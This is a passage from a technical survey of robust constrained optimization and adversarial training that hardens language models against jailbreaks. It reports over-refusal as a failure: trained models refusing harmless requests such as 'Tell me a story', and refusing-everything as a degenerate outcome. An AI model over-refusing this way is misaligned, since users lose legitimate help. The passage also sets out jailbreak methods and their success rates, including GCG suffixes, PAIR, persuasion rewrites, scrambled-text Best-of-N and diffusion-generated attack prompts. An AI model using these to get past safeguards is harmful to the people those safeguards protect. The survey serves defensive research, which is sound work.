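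At $\gamma=0.9$ the threshold is 3.645, on a scale from 0 to 10. Computing a policy's worst-case cost is easy here because an algorithm can check the environments one at a time, but finding a good policy is difficult.

The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a robust MDP. The goal of the puzzle is to determine whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C", is true.

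1. Each environment corresponds to a clause and sends the agent from the start to that clause's state.
2. There the agent picks one of the three variables in the clause and moves to that variable's state.
3. At the variable's state, it chooses "true" or "false". A choice that satisfies the clause leads to a free state forever. The other choice leads to a state that costs 1 per step forever.

Many clauses share the same variable states. A stationary policy chooses each variable's value in the same way regardless of which clause led to it. If a satisfying assignment exists, following it incurs no cost. If none exists, then for some clause, each of its three variables gets the wrong value with probability at least one half. A wrong value takes the agent to the costly state on the third step, where the remaining discounted cost is $0.9^3\times10=7.29$, so the expected cost for that clause is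 at least 3.645.

An algorithm with an error below 3.645 could therefore tell the two cases apart and solve the puzzle. An agent that ignores the clauses and tosses a fair coin at every variable also has a cost of exactly 3.645, so guaranteeing a better result than coin tosses is NP-hard in these problems.

The second result covers RCMDPs with rectangular environments, the setting in which dynamic programming works for a single cost. With several costs, finding a policy whose largest worst-case cost is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is NP-hard for every

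$$\epsilon<\frac{\gamma^2}{2(2-\gamma)},$$

which is about 0.368 at $\gamma=0.9$. Deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard too. In the proof's example at $\gamma=0.9$, all the limits are about 8.18. If the puzzle has a solution, some policy meets them; if it has none, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least 8.55.

Several limits undo the benefit of rectangularity, because meeting all of them is like facing an adversary who picks one cost function for the entire run, and that choice links the states again. The proof uses one cost function per clause, so it doesn't establish how hard the problem is with a small fixed number of limits. With rectangular environments and only one limit, dynamic programming can determine whether a feasible policy exists.

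### When descent works

The three-state trap depends on two environments that tie as the worst and require opposite changes. Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions, either of which rules this out if every state has a positive starting probability.

- Every policy has only one worst-case set of transition probabilities. Several cost functions may still tie.
- Among the environments that tie for a policy, one has the highest expected cost for every action in every state. An action that improves the policy there also improves it in the others.

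| What is uncertain | Does descent reach a near-optimal policy? |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (an ordinary MDP) | yes |
| Costs only | yes |
| $(s,a)$- or $r$-rectangular transitions, one cost | yes |
| Transitions, with a penalty that makes the worst case unique | yes |
| $s$-rectangular transitions | unknown, though dynamic programming works |
| Any finite set of transitions | not in general, NP-hard |
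| $(s,a)$-rectangular transitions, several costs | not in general, NP-hard |

A penalty on the adversary can make the worst case unique. Let $P_0$ be the nominal environment, the developer's best guess. The adversary then solves

$$\max_{P\in U}\;V_0(\pi,P)-\frac{\tau}{2}\|P-P_0\|^2.$$

If $U$ is convex and $\tau$ is large enough, there is exactly one solution, even without rectangularity. A KL penalty does the same when the adversary can choose any next-state distribution at each state and action. The worst environment then has a simple form:

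$$P(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\gamma\,V(s')}{\tau}\Big).$$

Suppose the agent always takes an action that leads to two states with equal probability, and the future cost from one is 2 higher than from the other. With $\gamma=0.9$, the adversary raises the probability of the worse state to 86% when $\tau=1$, but only to about 55% when $\tau=10$. A larger penalty makes the problem easier to solve, but the policy is then optimized against a weaker attack.

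Even where descent works, the guarantee is loose. The bound on the number of steps is of order

$$\frac{|A|^4\,|S|^2}{\epsilon^4\,(\min_s\mu(s))^4\,(1-\gamma)^{18}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. At $\gamma=0.9$, the last factor alone contributes $10^{18}$. Descent may be much faster in practice, and it is an open question whether a better bound exists.

### Two methods that avoid duality

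Before the hardness proof appeared, two groups had published methods that need neither a Lagrange multiplier nor a bisection. Ma and colleagues call theirs Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO). It keeps a record of the best objective achieved so far and allows a tolerance $\delta$ on every limit. At each step it does one of the following:

- If a constraint is violated by more than $\delta$, improve that constraint.
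- If the constraints are met but the objective is more than $\delta$ worse than the record, improve the objective.
- If everything is within tolerance, save the policy and set the record to its objective.

After $T$ steps, the output's objective value is within $O(1/\sqrt T) + O(c)$ of the best feasible value, where $c$ is the diameter of the uncertainty set. The diameter is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two environments in the set, over all states and actions. More training does not remove the $O(c)$ term, and the constraints may be violated by a similar amount. An earlier version of the paper left out $c$ because of a proof error found during public peer review.

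Kitamura and colleagues list RRPO's setting as NP-hard, and the corrected guarantee is consistent with that result. In the puzzle construction, different environments send the agent to different states with certainty, so $c=1$, the highest possible value. The guarantee then allows a constant error that more training can't remove.

One of RRPO's experiments used a grid world with a short route past obstacles and a longer, safer one. RRPO learned the longer route, while a non-robust version of it learned the short one, which is risky when the floor is slippery.

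Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, replace the bisection with a fixed constant $M$. Write $\bar V_n(\pi)$ for the worst-case total of cost $n$. The idea behind their algorithm, RNPG, is to solve

$$\min_\pi\;\max\Big\{\frac{\bar V_0(\pi)}{M},\;\max_{n\ge1}\big(\bar V_n(\pi)-d_n\big)\Big\}.$$

If a constraint is violated by enough, the second term is larger and descent reduces the violation; otherwise, descent reduces the objective. An exact solution violates the limits by at most $1/(M(1-\gamma))$, because any feasible policy keeps the maximum at or below that value. The experiments use $M=50$, which allows a violation of up to 0.2 at $\gamma=0.9$. If the optimal policy has a known amount of slack, solving a slightly stricter version of the problem removes the violation.

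With that slack, RNPG needs a number of steps of order $\epsilon^{-2}$ to find a feasible policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. The guarantee requires one policy to be optimal from every starting state at once. It also requires that, for some $\beta<1$ and every environment $P$ in the set,

$$\gamma\,P(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta\,P_0(s'\mid s,a).$$

This condition is much stronger than Ganguly and colleagues' description of it, which is that the nominal environment must allow every transition the adversary can use. At $\gamma=0.9$, the adversary can raise the probability of a transition by at most about 11% of its nominal value, so a 10% chance of a slip can rise to at most 11.1%. At $\gamma=0.99$, the maximum increase is about 1%.

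This condition excludes the hard cases at $\gamma=0.9$. For two environments to send the agent to different states with certainty, the nominal environment would have to give each of those states a probability above 0.9, which is impossible. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the hardness result, but only because the guarantee covers a much weaker adversary. Ganguly and colleagues leave relaxing both assumptions to future work.

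The experiments didn't enforce the condition on $P$, but the method still did well. On a six-state river-swimming task, RNPG finished in 49 seconds and met the safety limit. EpiRC-PGS took between 191 and 290 seconds, depending on the discount factor, and never found a feasible policy.

Satheesh and colleagues adapt the same objective to average cost per step, without discounting ($\gamma=1$). Ganguly and colleagues' condition can't hold in this setting, because $P$ and $P_0$ both sum to 1 and so can't satisfy $P\le\beta P_0$ with $\beta<1$. Satheesh and colleagues instead assume a bound on how much larger a policy's performance gap can be in the worst environment than in the nominal one.

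### What carries over to language models

The theorems apply to problems small enough for a table with one row per state, and a language model has no such table. If there are $10^{450}$ possible prompts, at least one has a starting probability of $10^{-450}$ or less, so the bound on descent includes a factor of at least $10^{1800}$. The bound also goes to infinity as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, and Safe RLHF does not discount, which means $\gamma = 1$.

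The duality failure, on the other hand, comes from stationary policies, and a language model can remember. Its state is the whole transcript, so two different conversations never lead to the same state. Suppose conversations have a maximum length. For a complete transcript $h$, let $w_\pi(h)$ be the product of the probabilities of the model's own tokens, $u_P(h)$ the product of the probabilities of the user's messages, and $c(h)$ the total cost. Then

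$$V_c(\pi,P)=\sum_h w_\pi(h)\,u_P(h)\,c(h).$$

This is linear in $w_\pi$, and $w_\pi$ is the same whatever the user does. The possible values of $w_\pi$ form a convex set. The worst-case cost is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, and the worst-case reward is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave. If some policy meets the limit with slack, strong duality holds. Memory removes the duality gap, as with the robot's coin toss.

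Memory also solves the puzzle problems. An agent that remembers which clause it came from can always give an answer that satisfies that clause, so its cost is zero even when the puzzle has no solution. Deciding feasibility, the other hard part, is trivial if refusing is always allowed and its cost is below the limit. The problem is still hard to solve because the sum runs over an astronomical number of transcripts.

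The guarantees for RRPO and RNPG offer little protection against jailbreaks. An attacker can type any message, so two possible users can have no messages in common, and the diameter $c$ is 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, RNPG's condition lets a jailbreak that ordinary users send once in a million messages become only about 11% more common, but a real attacker sends it every time.

The conflict between worst cases does carry over, because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose two prompts tie as the worst, and the model treats them almost alike. The first asks how to treat an overdose, and someone could die if the model refuses. The second asks how to poison someone, and someone could die if the model answers. A small shift towards answering reduces harm on the first prompt and increases it on the second, while a small shift towards refusing does the opposite. The network may well be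 able to represent a policy that answers the first and refuses the second, but if every small change to the weights makes one of the two worse, descent on the worst prompt will not find that policy.

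## Searching for attack prompts during training

Descent on the worst prompt can only begin once the training loop has found a bad one. The inner maximization does this, and it has to run many times, because training on an attack usually teaches the policy to refuse that attack. The obvious quantity to maximize is the expected cost $C(x)$, but estimating it takes many sampled responses per prompt and a cost model to score them. Most methods use a cheaper target. They fix a harmful response $y_h$ in advance, usually one that opens by agreeing to the request, and look for the prompt that makes it most likely:

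$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x'\in N(x)}\;\log\pi(y_h\mid x').$$

A single run of the model gives this probability exactly. But the search tests for only one response, so a prompt that gets the model to give the same harmful information in different words may get a low score.

As before, $N(x)$ contains the changes an attacker may make to the request $x$. The methods below differ mainly in how they define $N(x)$. They are all penalty methods, because they add a harm term and a helpfulness term with fixed weights. None of them has a threshold $d$ or a multiplier that rises while the policy violates a limit.

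### Searching token by token

An attacker who can add 20 tokens to a request has about $10^{90}$ suffixes to choose from if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The gradient estimates how much each token swap would raise the probability of $y_h$, but the estimate is only accurate for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used search method, therefore uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, runs the model on hundreds of them, keeps the best and repeats. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that a full GCG attack on one request takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

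*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, used GCG for training anyway. Its method, R2D2, fine-tunes the policy on requests with GCG suffixes and saves time by updating the suffixes only every few training steps. The loss has three terms, which later methods kept. The first lowers the probability of the harmful response, the second raises the probability of a refusal, and the third keeps good answers likely on a separate set of ordinary requests. Without the third term, the model could start refusing everything.

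Even with the shortcut, each adversarial example required 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) and 5 backward passes (gradient computations), according to Xhonneux and colleagues. One weight update took about 26 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

*HarmBench* reports that GCG and the other gradient attacks never succeeded against the R2D2 model on one part of the benchmark's test set. Several attacks in ordinary language succeeded on 5% to 10% of requests, and plain requests with no attack succeeded 10% of the time. Since R2D2 resisted requests better with an adversarial suffix than without one, it probably learned, in part, to recognize suffixes.

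Xhonneux and colleagues found a clearer sign of narrow learning. Datasets of harmful requests consist largely of commands that begin with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The R2D2 model had learned to refuse that grammatical form, so it refused "Tell me a story" but would answer "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?" Their own models showed the same pattern but refused far fewer harmless requests.

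### Searching among embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. An embedding can change slightly, so a search over embeddings can follow the gradient as it would for an image. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, adds a vector $\delta_i$ of length at most $\epsilon$ to the embedding of each token in the request. Writing $x+\delta$ for the result, the inner problem is

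$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon\;\text{for all }i}\;\log\pi(y_h\mid x+\delta).$$

Ten gradient steps are enough to produce an adversarial example. This takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, about 128 times fewer than in R2D2. A weight update takes 3.2 seconds, on a batch a quarter the size of R2D2's.

The outer problem has a part for harmful requests and a part for ordinary ones. With $y_s$ for the refusal, it is

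$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log\pi(y_h\mid x+\delta)-\log\pi(y_s\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose that, under the perturbation found, the policy gives the harmful response a probability of 20% and the refusal 10%. The first part is then $\log 2\approx0.69$. If an update changes these probabilities to 2% and 50%, the first part drops to $-3.2$. It could keep dropping because $\log\pi(y_h)$ has no lower limit, so CAT sets a cut-off for each term, past which the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size. This is the closest the method comes to a threshold, since once the refusal is likely enough under attack, training almost stops raising its probability.

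The same paper offers a variant called CAPO, which uses a loss from preference training. CAPO compares each of the two responses' probabilities with its value under the original model and aims for a fixed gap between the two changes. It needs no data on ordinary requests.

The experiments covered five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each tested on 40 harmful requests. On Gemma and Zephyr, CAT made all three text attacks less successful. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies, still succeeded often on Phi-3-mini and Mistral. Running CAPO on Gemma without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the extra fine-tuning alone does not explain CAPO's effect. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The stated p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would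 give, so the correlation is weak evidence for a general rule.

The radius used in the relaxation is between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 141% of that length apart, so the set around a prompt probably contains no other text. The search also never adds a token, whereas suffixes and role-play jailbreaks do. Even a perfect solution to CAT's inner problem would therefore cover almost no real jailbreaks, so CAT's protection against text attacks has to come from generalization.

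Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations of the network's hidden layers instead of the embeddings. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the perturbations in Casper and colleagues' 2024 version push the model away from the right answer without aiming at any particular harmful one. Sheshadri and colleagues applied LAT later that year to harmful behaviour that survives safety training. Activations may be a better place to search than embeddings if they reflect a request's meaning more than its wording. But a perturbed activation, like a perturbed embedding, may not correspond to any text.

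### Why training on vectors helps against text

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation based on a much simpler model. Each prompt is a small regression problem with $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, where $y_i=w^\top x_i$ for a hidden vector $w$, followed by a new point $x_q$. An embedding matrix $W$ first turns each $x_i$ into a vector, and a transformer with linear attention then has to predict $w^\top x_q$ from the examples.

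During training, the adversary may move the embedding of every example by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, the adversary works on the inputs themselves and may move the last $M$ of them by up to $\rho$, which plays the part of a hostile suffix. The expected error under this attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

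where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained $W$, the factors by which it stretches different directions. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound. If every $\sigma_i$ is 1, raising $\epsilon$ from 1 to 2 divides the first term by 8.5. Training on perturbed embeddings makes the model respond less strongly to each example, and since a change to an input reaches the model as a change to its embedding, attacks on inputs lose strength too.

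Some of this robustness comes from making the model less useful. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, the prediction shrinks towards zero for any examples as $\epsilon$ grows with $W$ fixed. No attacker can influence a prediction that is always zero, but its error is large, and the $O(1)$ term absorbs that error. Always predicting zero is the regression counterpart of refusing every request. The bound also depends only on the size of $\epsilon$ relative to the embeddings. Doubling $\epsilon$ and every $\sigma_i$ leaves it unchanged, and training can change the $\sigma_i$. Real language models are not linear and do not solve regression problems, so the theorem is at best an analogy for them.

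The theory predicts that singular values should be neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang tested this by adding a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT. Results were mixed across six models. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little change in helpfulness. On Vicuna-7B, helpfulness, measured by win rate against a reference model, rose from 37% to 65%, while GCG's success rate rose slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness fell from 46% to 30%.

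The new runs also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the CAT runs, and lighter adversarial training alone could explain Vicuna's gain. Changing the weight of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1 made little consistent difference, which would be surprising if the penalty caused the gain.

### Rewriting the request first

*MixAT* (2025) combines both kinds of search. It rewrites a harmful request in ordinary language and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version:

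$$N(x)=\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in R(x),\;\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\},$$

where $R(x)$ contains rewordings produced by PAP, an attack that applies a stock of persuasion strategies. In each batch, the embedding search starts from a rewording with probability $\alpha$ and from the original request otherwise. A rewording moves the starting point a long way through the space of prompts, which a small perturbation cannot do, and the perturbation then covers the neighbourhood of the new point cheaply.

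The evaluation tested Zephyr-7B and other models against seven attacks, counting the plain request as one. The last column in this table gives the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

| Training on Zephyr-7B | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Any of the seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 45% | 77.5% |
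| CAT | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% |
| PAP rewordings only | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Rewordings or embeddings, separately | 10% | 2.5% | 15% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training on one kind of attack mostly protects against that kind. R2D2 stopped GCG completely and persuasion hardly at all, and training on rewordings alone did the reverse. Training on both sharply lowers the figures in the last column. It is less certain whether the perturbation should be added to the rewording, as in MixAT, or alternate with it, because the rates of 15% and 22.5% correspond to only 6 and 9 requests out of 40. Adding GCG suffixes lowered the count to 3 but made training eight times as expensive.

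LAT did poorly in this comparison. At least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests against a version retrained by the MixAT team. Another version lowered this rate to 52.5%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. LAT's publicly released Llama3-8B model did better, with an attack success rate of 40%.

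Individual success rates can vary a lot between evaluations. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a 40% success rate for PAIR against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reports the opposite order, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT, though both teams tested versions of Zephyr-7B on small sets of HarmBench requests. PAIR's strength depends on the language model that does the rewriting and on settings such as the prompt format, so a difference in setup is the most likely cause.

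### Two ways to miss an attack

All these methods start from a list of harmful requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the list is now the weaker part. A model may refuse a request with an optimized suffix but answer the same request in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and an attacker can write such prompts without using gradients.

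They separate two errors. Let $q$ be the distribution of harmful prompts that people might write, and $\hat{D}$ the finite training set. Let $\ell(x)$ be the policy's highest loss within the allowed perturbations of $x$, and $\hat{\ell}(x)$ the loss at the perturbation that the search actually finds. Training lowers the average of $\hat{\ell}$ over $\hat{D}$, whereas the developer wants a low average of $\ell$ over $q$. The difference splits into

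$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}}[\hat{\ell}]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}}[\ell]}_{\text{coverage error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}}[\ell-\hat{\ell}]}_{\text{search error}}.$$

Taking more gradient steps or using a better optimizer reduces the search error but not the coverage error. The model that refused "Tell me a story" had a coverage error because its training set contained almost no politely worded harmful requests.

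The two errors are also associated with different kinds of attack. A GCG suffix exploits the quirks of one set of weights and often fails on other models. A natural rewording that works on one model tends to work on others, because the models are trained on similar text.

### Generating the missing prompts

Reducing the coverage error requires new prompts that could plausibly lead to a harmful response. An ordinary language model is hard to use for generating them because it produces responses from prompts. A diffusion language model can fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, so if the response is fixed and the prompt is masked, it generates prompts that could precede that response. This technique is called inpainting, and Hu and colleagues use it in their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT).

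1. Take the harmful behaviours in HarmBench's training set, each with a response that complies.
2. For each response, have the diffusion model LLaDA-8B write 1,000 prompts.
3. Run the target model on every prompt, let an automated judge score the answers for harm, and keep the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, 1,600 in all.
4. Train on these prompts with CAT's embedding search.

The objective is

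$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y_h}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid y_h)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log\pi(y_h\mid x+\delta)-\log\pi(y_s\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{ordinary}}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p(\cdot\mid y_h)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for a given response, $\pi_0$ is the policy before adversarial training, and $w$ is a fixed weight. The outer expectation deals with coverage and the inner maximum with search. DAT drops CAT's cut-offs and sets the radius so high that only the number of gradient steps limits the perturbation. (The CAT baseline in the experiments got the same changes.)

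A theorem bounds the remaining coverage error in terms of the diffusion model's quality. Suppose that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$ and that, averaged over harmful responses, the total variation distance between $q(\cdot\mid y_h)$ and $p(\cdot\mid y_h)$ is at most $\phi$. Then the average robust loss over real prompts differs from the average over generated prompts by at most $2M\phi$. For one response, the difference is $\sum_x\ell(x)\,(q(x\mid y_h)-p(x\mid y_h))$. Its size is at most $2M$ times the total variation distance, because no $\ell(x)$ exceeds $M$ in size and the absolute differences in probability add up to twice that distance.

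The theorem's guarantee then depends on $\phi$, which the paper assumes but does not measure. If 5% of real prompts are in languages that the diffusion model never generates, $\phi$ is at least 0.05. Even a small $\phi$ would not rule out jailbreaks. With $M=1$ and $\phi=0.01$, the two averages differ by at most 0.02, but a family that makes up 1% of real prompts could be missing from the generated ones, and the policy could fail on every prompt in it. The harmful responses come from a fixed list, so the theorem also does not cover harmful topics that the list omits.

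The theorem also doesn't cover the third step, which keeps only the top 1.6% of the distribution. The filtered distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.984 from the original. Even with a perfect diffusion model, the bound for the filtered prompts would be about $1.97M$, only slightly below the $2M$ bound that holds for any two distributions.

The filter helps a great deal in practice. When the models complied equally often with harmless requests, the inpainting attack succeeded on 22% of test behaviours against a model trained on the 16 best prompts per behaviour, compared with 61% against one trained on the 16 worst. Picking the best 16 of 1,000 is a crude text search for attack prompts. This search may explain more of DAT's success than the match between generated and real prompts that the theorem describes.

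### What better coverage achieved

Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. They used GCG, PAIR and three other attacks. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, odd characters and random capitals. Another attack samples 1,000 responses to the unaltered request. Inpainting uses a set of 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. The table gives attack success rates.

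| Training on Llama3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Inpainting | Any attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
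| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

(Circuit breakers retrain the model's internal representations of harmful content so that they lead to refusals.)

CAT fails on only 4% of behaviours under GCG, but on 88% when a success by any attack counts as a failure. Unlike CAT, the model trained without embedding search resists inpainting, but it fails against scrambled text 88% of the time. DAT, which combines the two methods, still fails on about a third of behaviours under inpainting. However, none of its failure rates exceeds 36%, while every other model in the table reaches at least 77% under some attack.

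On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of behaviours after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT.

DAT leads only because of its result on the inpainting attack, though, which generates prompts in the same way as DAT's training data. The share of behaviours broken by at least one of the other four attacks must lie between the highest of their individual success rates and the sum of all four. That range is 4% to 10% for MixAT, 8% to 18% for DAT and 13% to 17% for CAT. Against attacks unlike its training prompts, DAT may therefore be no better than CAT and is probably somewhat worse than MixAT.

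The inpainting results still count against the earlier methods. Diffusion prompts written for Llama3-8B also worked on other models more often than GCG suffixes did, so they exploit a weakness that many models share. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT failed because it trained on attacks specific to one model, such as GCG. But most of MixAT's text comes from PAP's persuasive rewordings, which are in ordinary language, so it seems more likely that MixAT failed because its training prompts covered too narrow a range of styles.

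Training on more prompts per behaviour improved coverage. Increasing the number from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%, an average of about 8 percentage points per doubling. The DAT model in the table was also trained on 16 prompts per behaviour, but inpainting succeeds against it 32% of the time. The models in the scaling test complied with fewer harmless prompts, which may explain the difference.

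With 100 behaviours, the 36% rate has a margin of error of about 9 points. That sample is large enough to separate DAT from MixAT in the last column, but too small to tell whether the gap between 8% and 4% under GCG is real. The same automated judge, StrongREJECT, selected the training prompts and scored the test, so training and testing could both miss harmful answers that it tends to overlook. The suite of attacks was also fixed in advance. PAIR adjusts its prompts to the target and GCG follows the target's gradients, but no one designed an attack specifically against DAT.

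DAT's text prompts are also limited because the team generated and filtered them before training, by testing them on the undefended model. The embedding search adapts to every change in the weights, but the wording of the prompts stays the same for all six passes through the data.

### Giving hard prompts more weight

CAT, MixAT and DAT average the loss over their training prompts. If the policy still fails on a few of them, those few have little effect on the update. WARDEN, the method in which Zhang and colleagues apply the KL-ball dual to adversarial training, leaves the search for attacks alone and changes the averaging. Differentiating the log-sum-exp formula shows what happens. Example $i$ in a batch, with adversarial loss $L_i$, contributes to the update with weight

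$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose three examples have a loss of 0 and a fourth has a loss of 2. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 25%. The fourth example gets 33% at $\tau=5$ and 71% at $\tau=1$. The weights act like the distribution of attack prompts defined by giving each prompt its own multiplier, except that the overall weight on harm stays fixed.

The best $\tau$ depends on the losses in the batch and on the radius of the KL ball. It is the sum of an adjustable part, $\lambda$, and a small constant that keeps $\tau$ above zero. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of setting $\lambda$. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, the average success rate over four attacks was 44.1% without reweighting, 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9% when training adjusted $\lambda$ gradually from 5, and 20.6% when the program solved for the best $\lambda$ at every step. Solving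 for $\lambda$ by bisection takes very little compute because the dual problem has only one variable.

A radius of about 0.1 nats worked best in these tests. At that radius, the hardest tenth of the examples can receive at most 26% of the weight. Larger radii made the model less robust, possibly because a few examples dominated each update.

| Model and base method | Average ASR before | Average ASR with WARDEN |
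| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3% | 0% |

The gains are largest where the base method left many failures. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 67.5% to 32.5%, and that of GCG from 55% to 27.5%, with general ability about the same. The improvement on Zephyr with CAPO is less convincing because the model also began to refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The MixAT success rates are too close to zero to show much. Each attack ran on 40 behaviours, so one behaviour changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 points and the average by about 0.6.

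WARDEN does not widen the range of attacks covered in training, because a KL ball around the training data gives no weight to prompts outside that data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting known examples guarantees nothing against very different attacks. They tested with plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The average attack success rate against MixAT's Llama3-8B model on these four tests was 3.1% before any reweighting. But a version of the same model with additional GCG training failed on 77% of behaviours when Hu and colleagues added inpainting to the attacks.

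## Training an attacker and a defender together

DAT's text prompts stay fixed during training, but a second language model, the attacker, can keep writing new ones as the policy changes. The defender, which is the policy developers want to release, answers these prompts, and training updates both models. Once the defender resists one kind of prompt, the attacker gets no more reward for that kind and has to try another.

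The simplest reward for the attacker still uses a fixed harmful response. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, take prompts that each come with a safer response $y_s$ and a more harmful one $y_h$. The attacker writes several versions $x'$ of a prompt, and each version gets the score

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x')}{\pi(y_s\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x')}.$$

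A version scores well if it makes the defender favour the harmful response $y_h$ over the safe response $y_s$ more strongly than the original model does. With $\alpha=1$, if the defender makes $y_h$ four times as likely as $y_s$ and the original model makes it twice as likely, the score is $\log 2\approx0.69$. DPO then trains the attacker to prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest-scoring one, and the defender to prefer $y_s$ to $y_h$ on the highest-scoring version.

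This needs no judge, but the score doesn't depend on whether $x'$ stays faithful to the original request, so the attacker can raise the score by asking an innocent question that $y_h$ answers. On Mistral-7B, the share of outputs that a safety classifier flagged fell from 5.88% to 0.43%, and the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, fell from 6.78 to 6.59. Ordinary DPO on the same data, with no attacker, lowered the flagged share to 2.12%, about two thirds of the improvement.

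### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let the defender answer freely and use a classifier to judge the result. (This is not the Liu team that worked on constrained DPO.) In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single network acts as attacker or defender depending on its instructions.

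1. Draw a seed from 26,000 plain requests in the WildJailbreak dataset, half of them harmful and half benign. Benign seeds often resemble harmful ones. One asks for a program that reads public government files, and its harmful counterpart asks for one that deletes government files.
2. Give half of the seeds to the attacker to rewrite. A harmful seed should become a stealthier request with the same aim, and a benign seed should become a suspicious-looking request that is still harmless. The other seeds go to the defender unchanged.
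3. Have the defender answer. Both roles first write out private reasoning, which the other role never sees.
4. Ask WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
5. Turn these labels into rewards and update the shared weights with a variant of PPO.

The defender receives a reward of $+a$ for a harmless response and $-a$ for a harmful one. It also receives $+b$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and $-b$ for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total.

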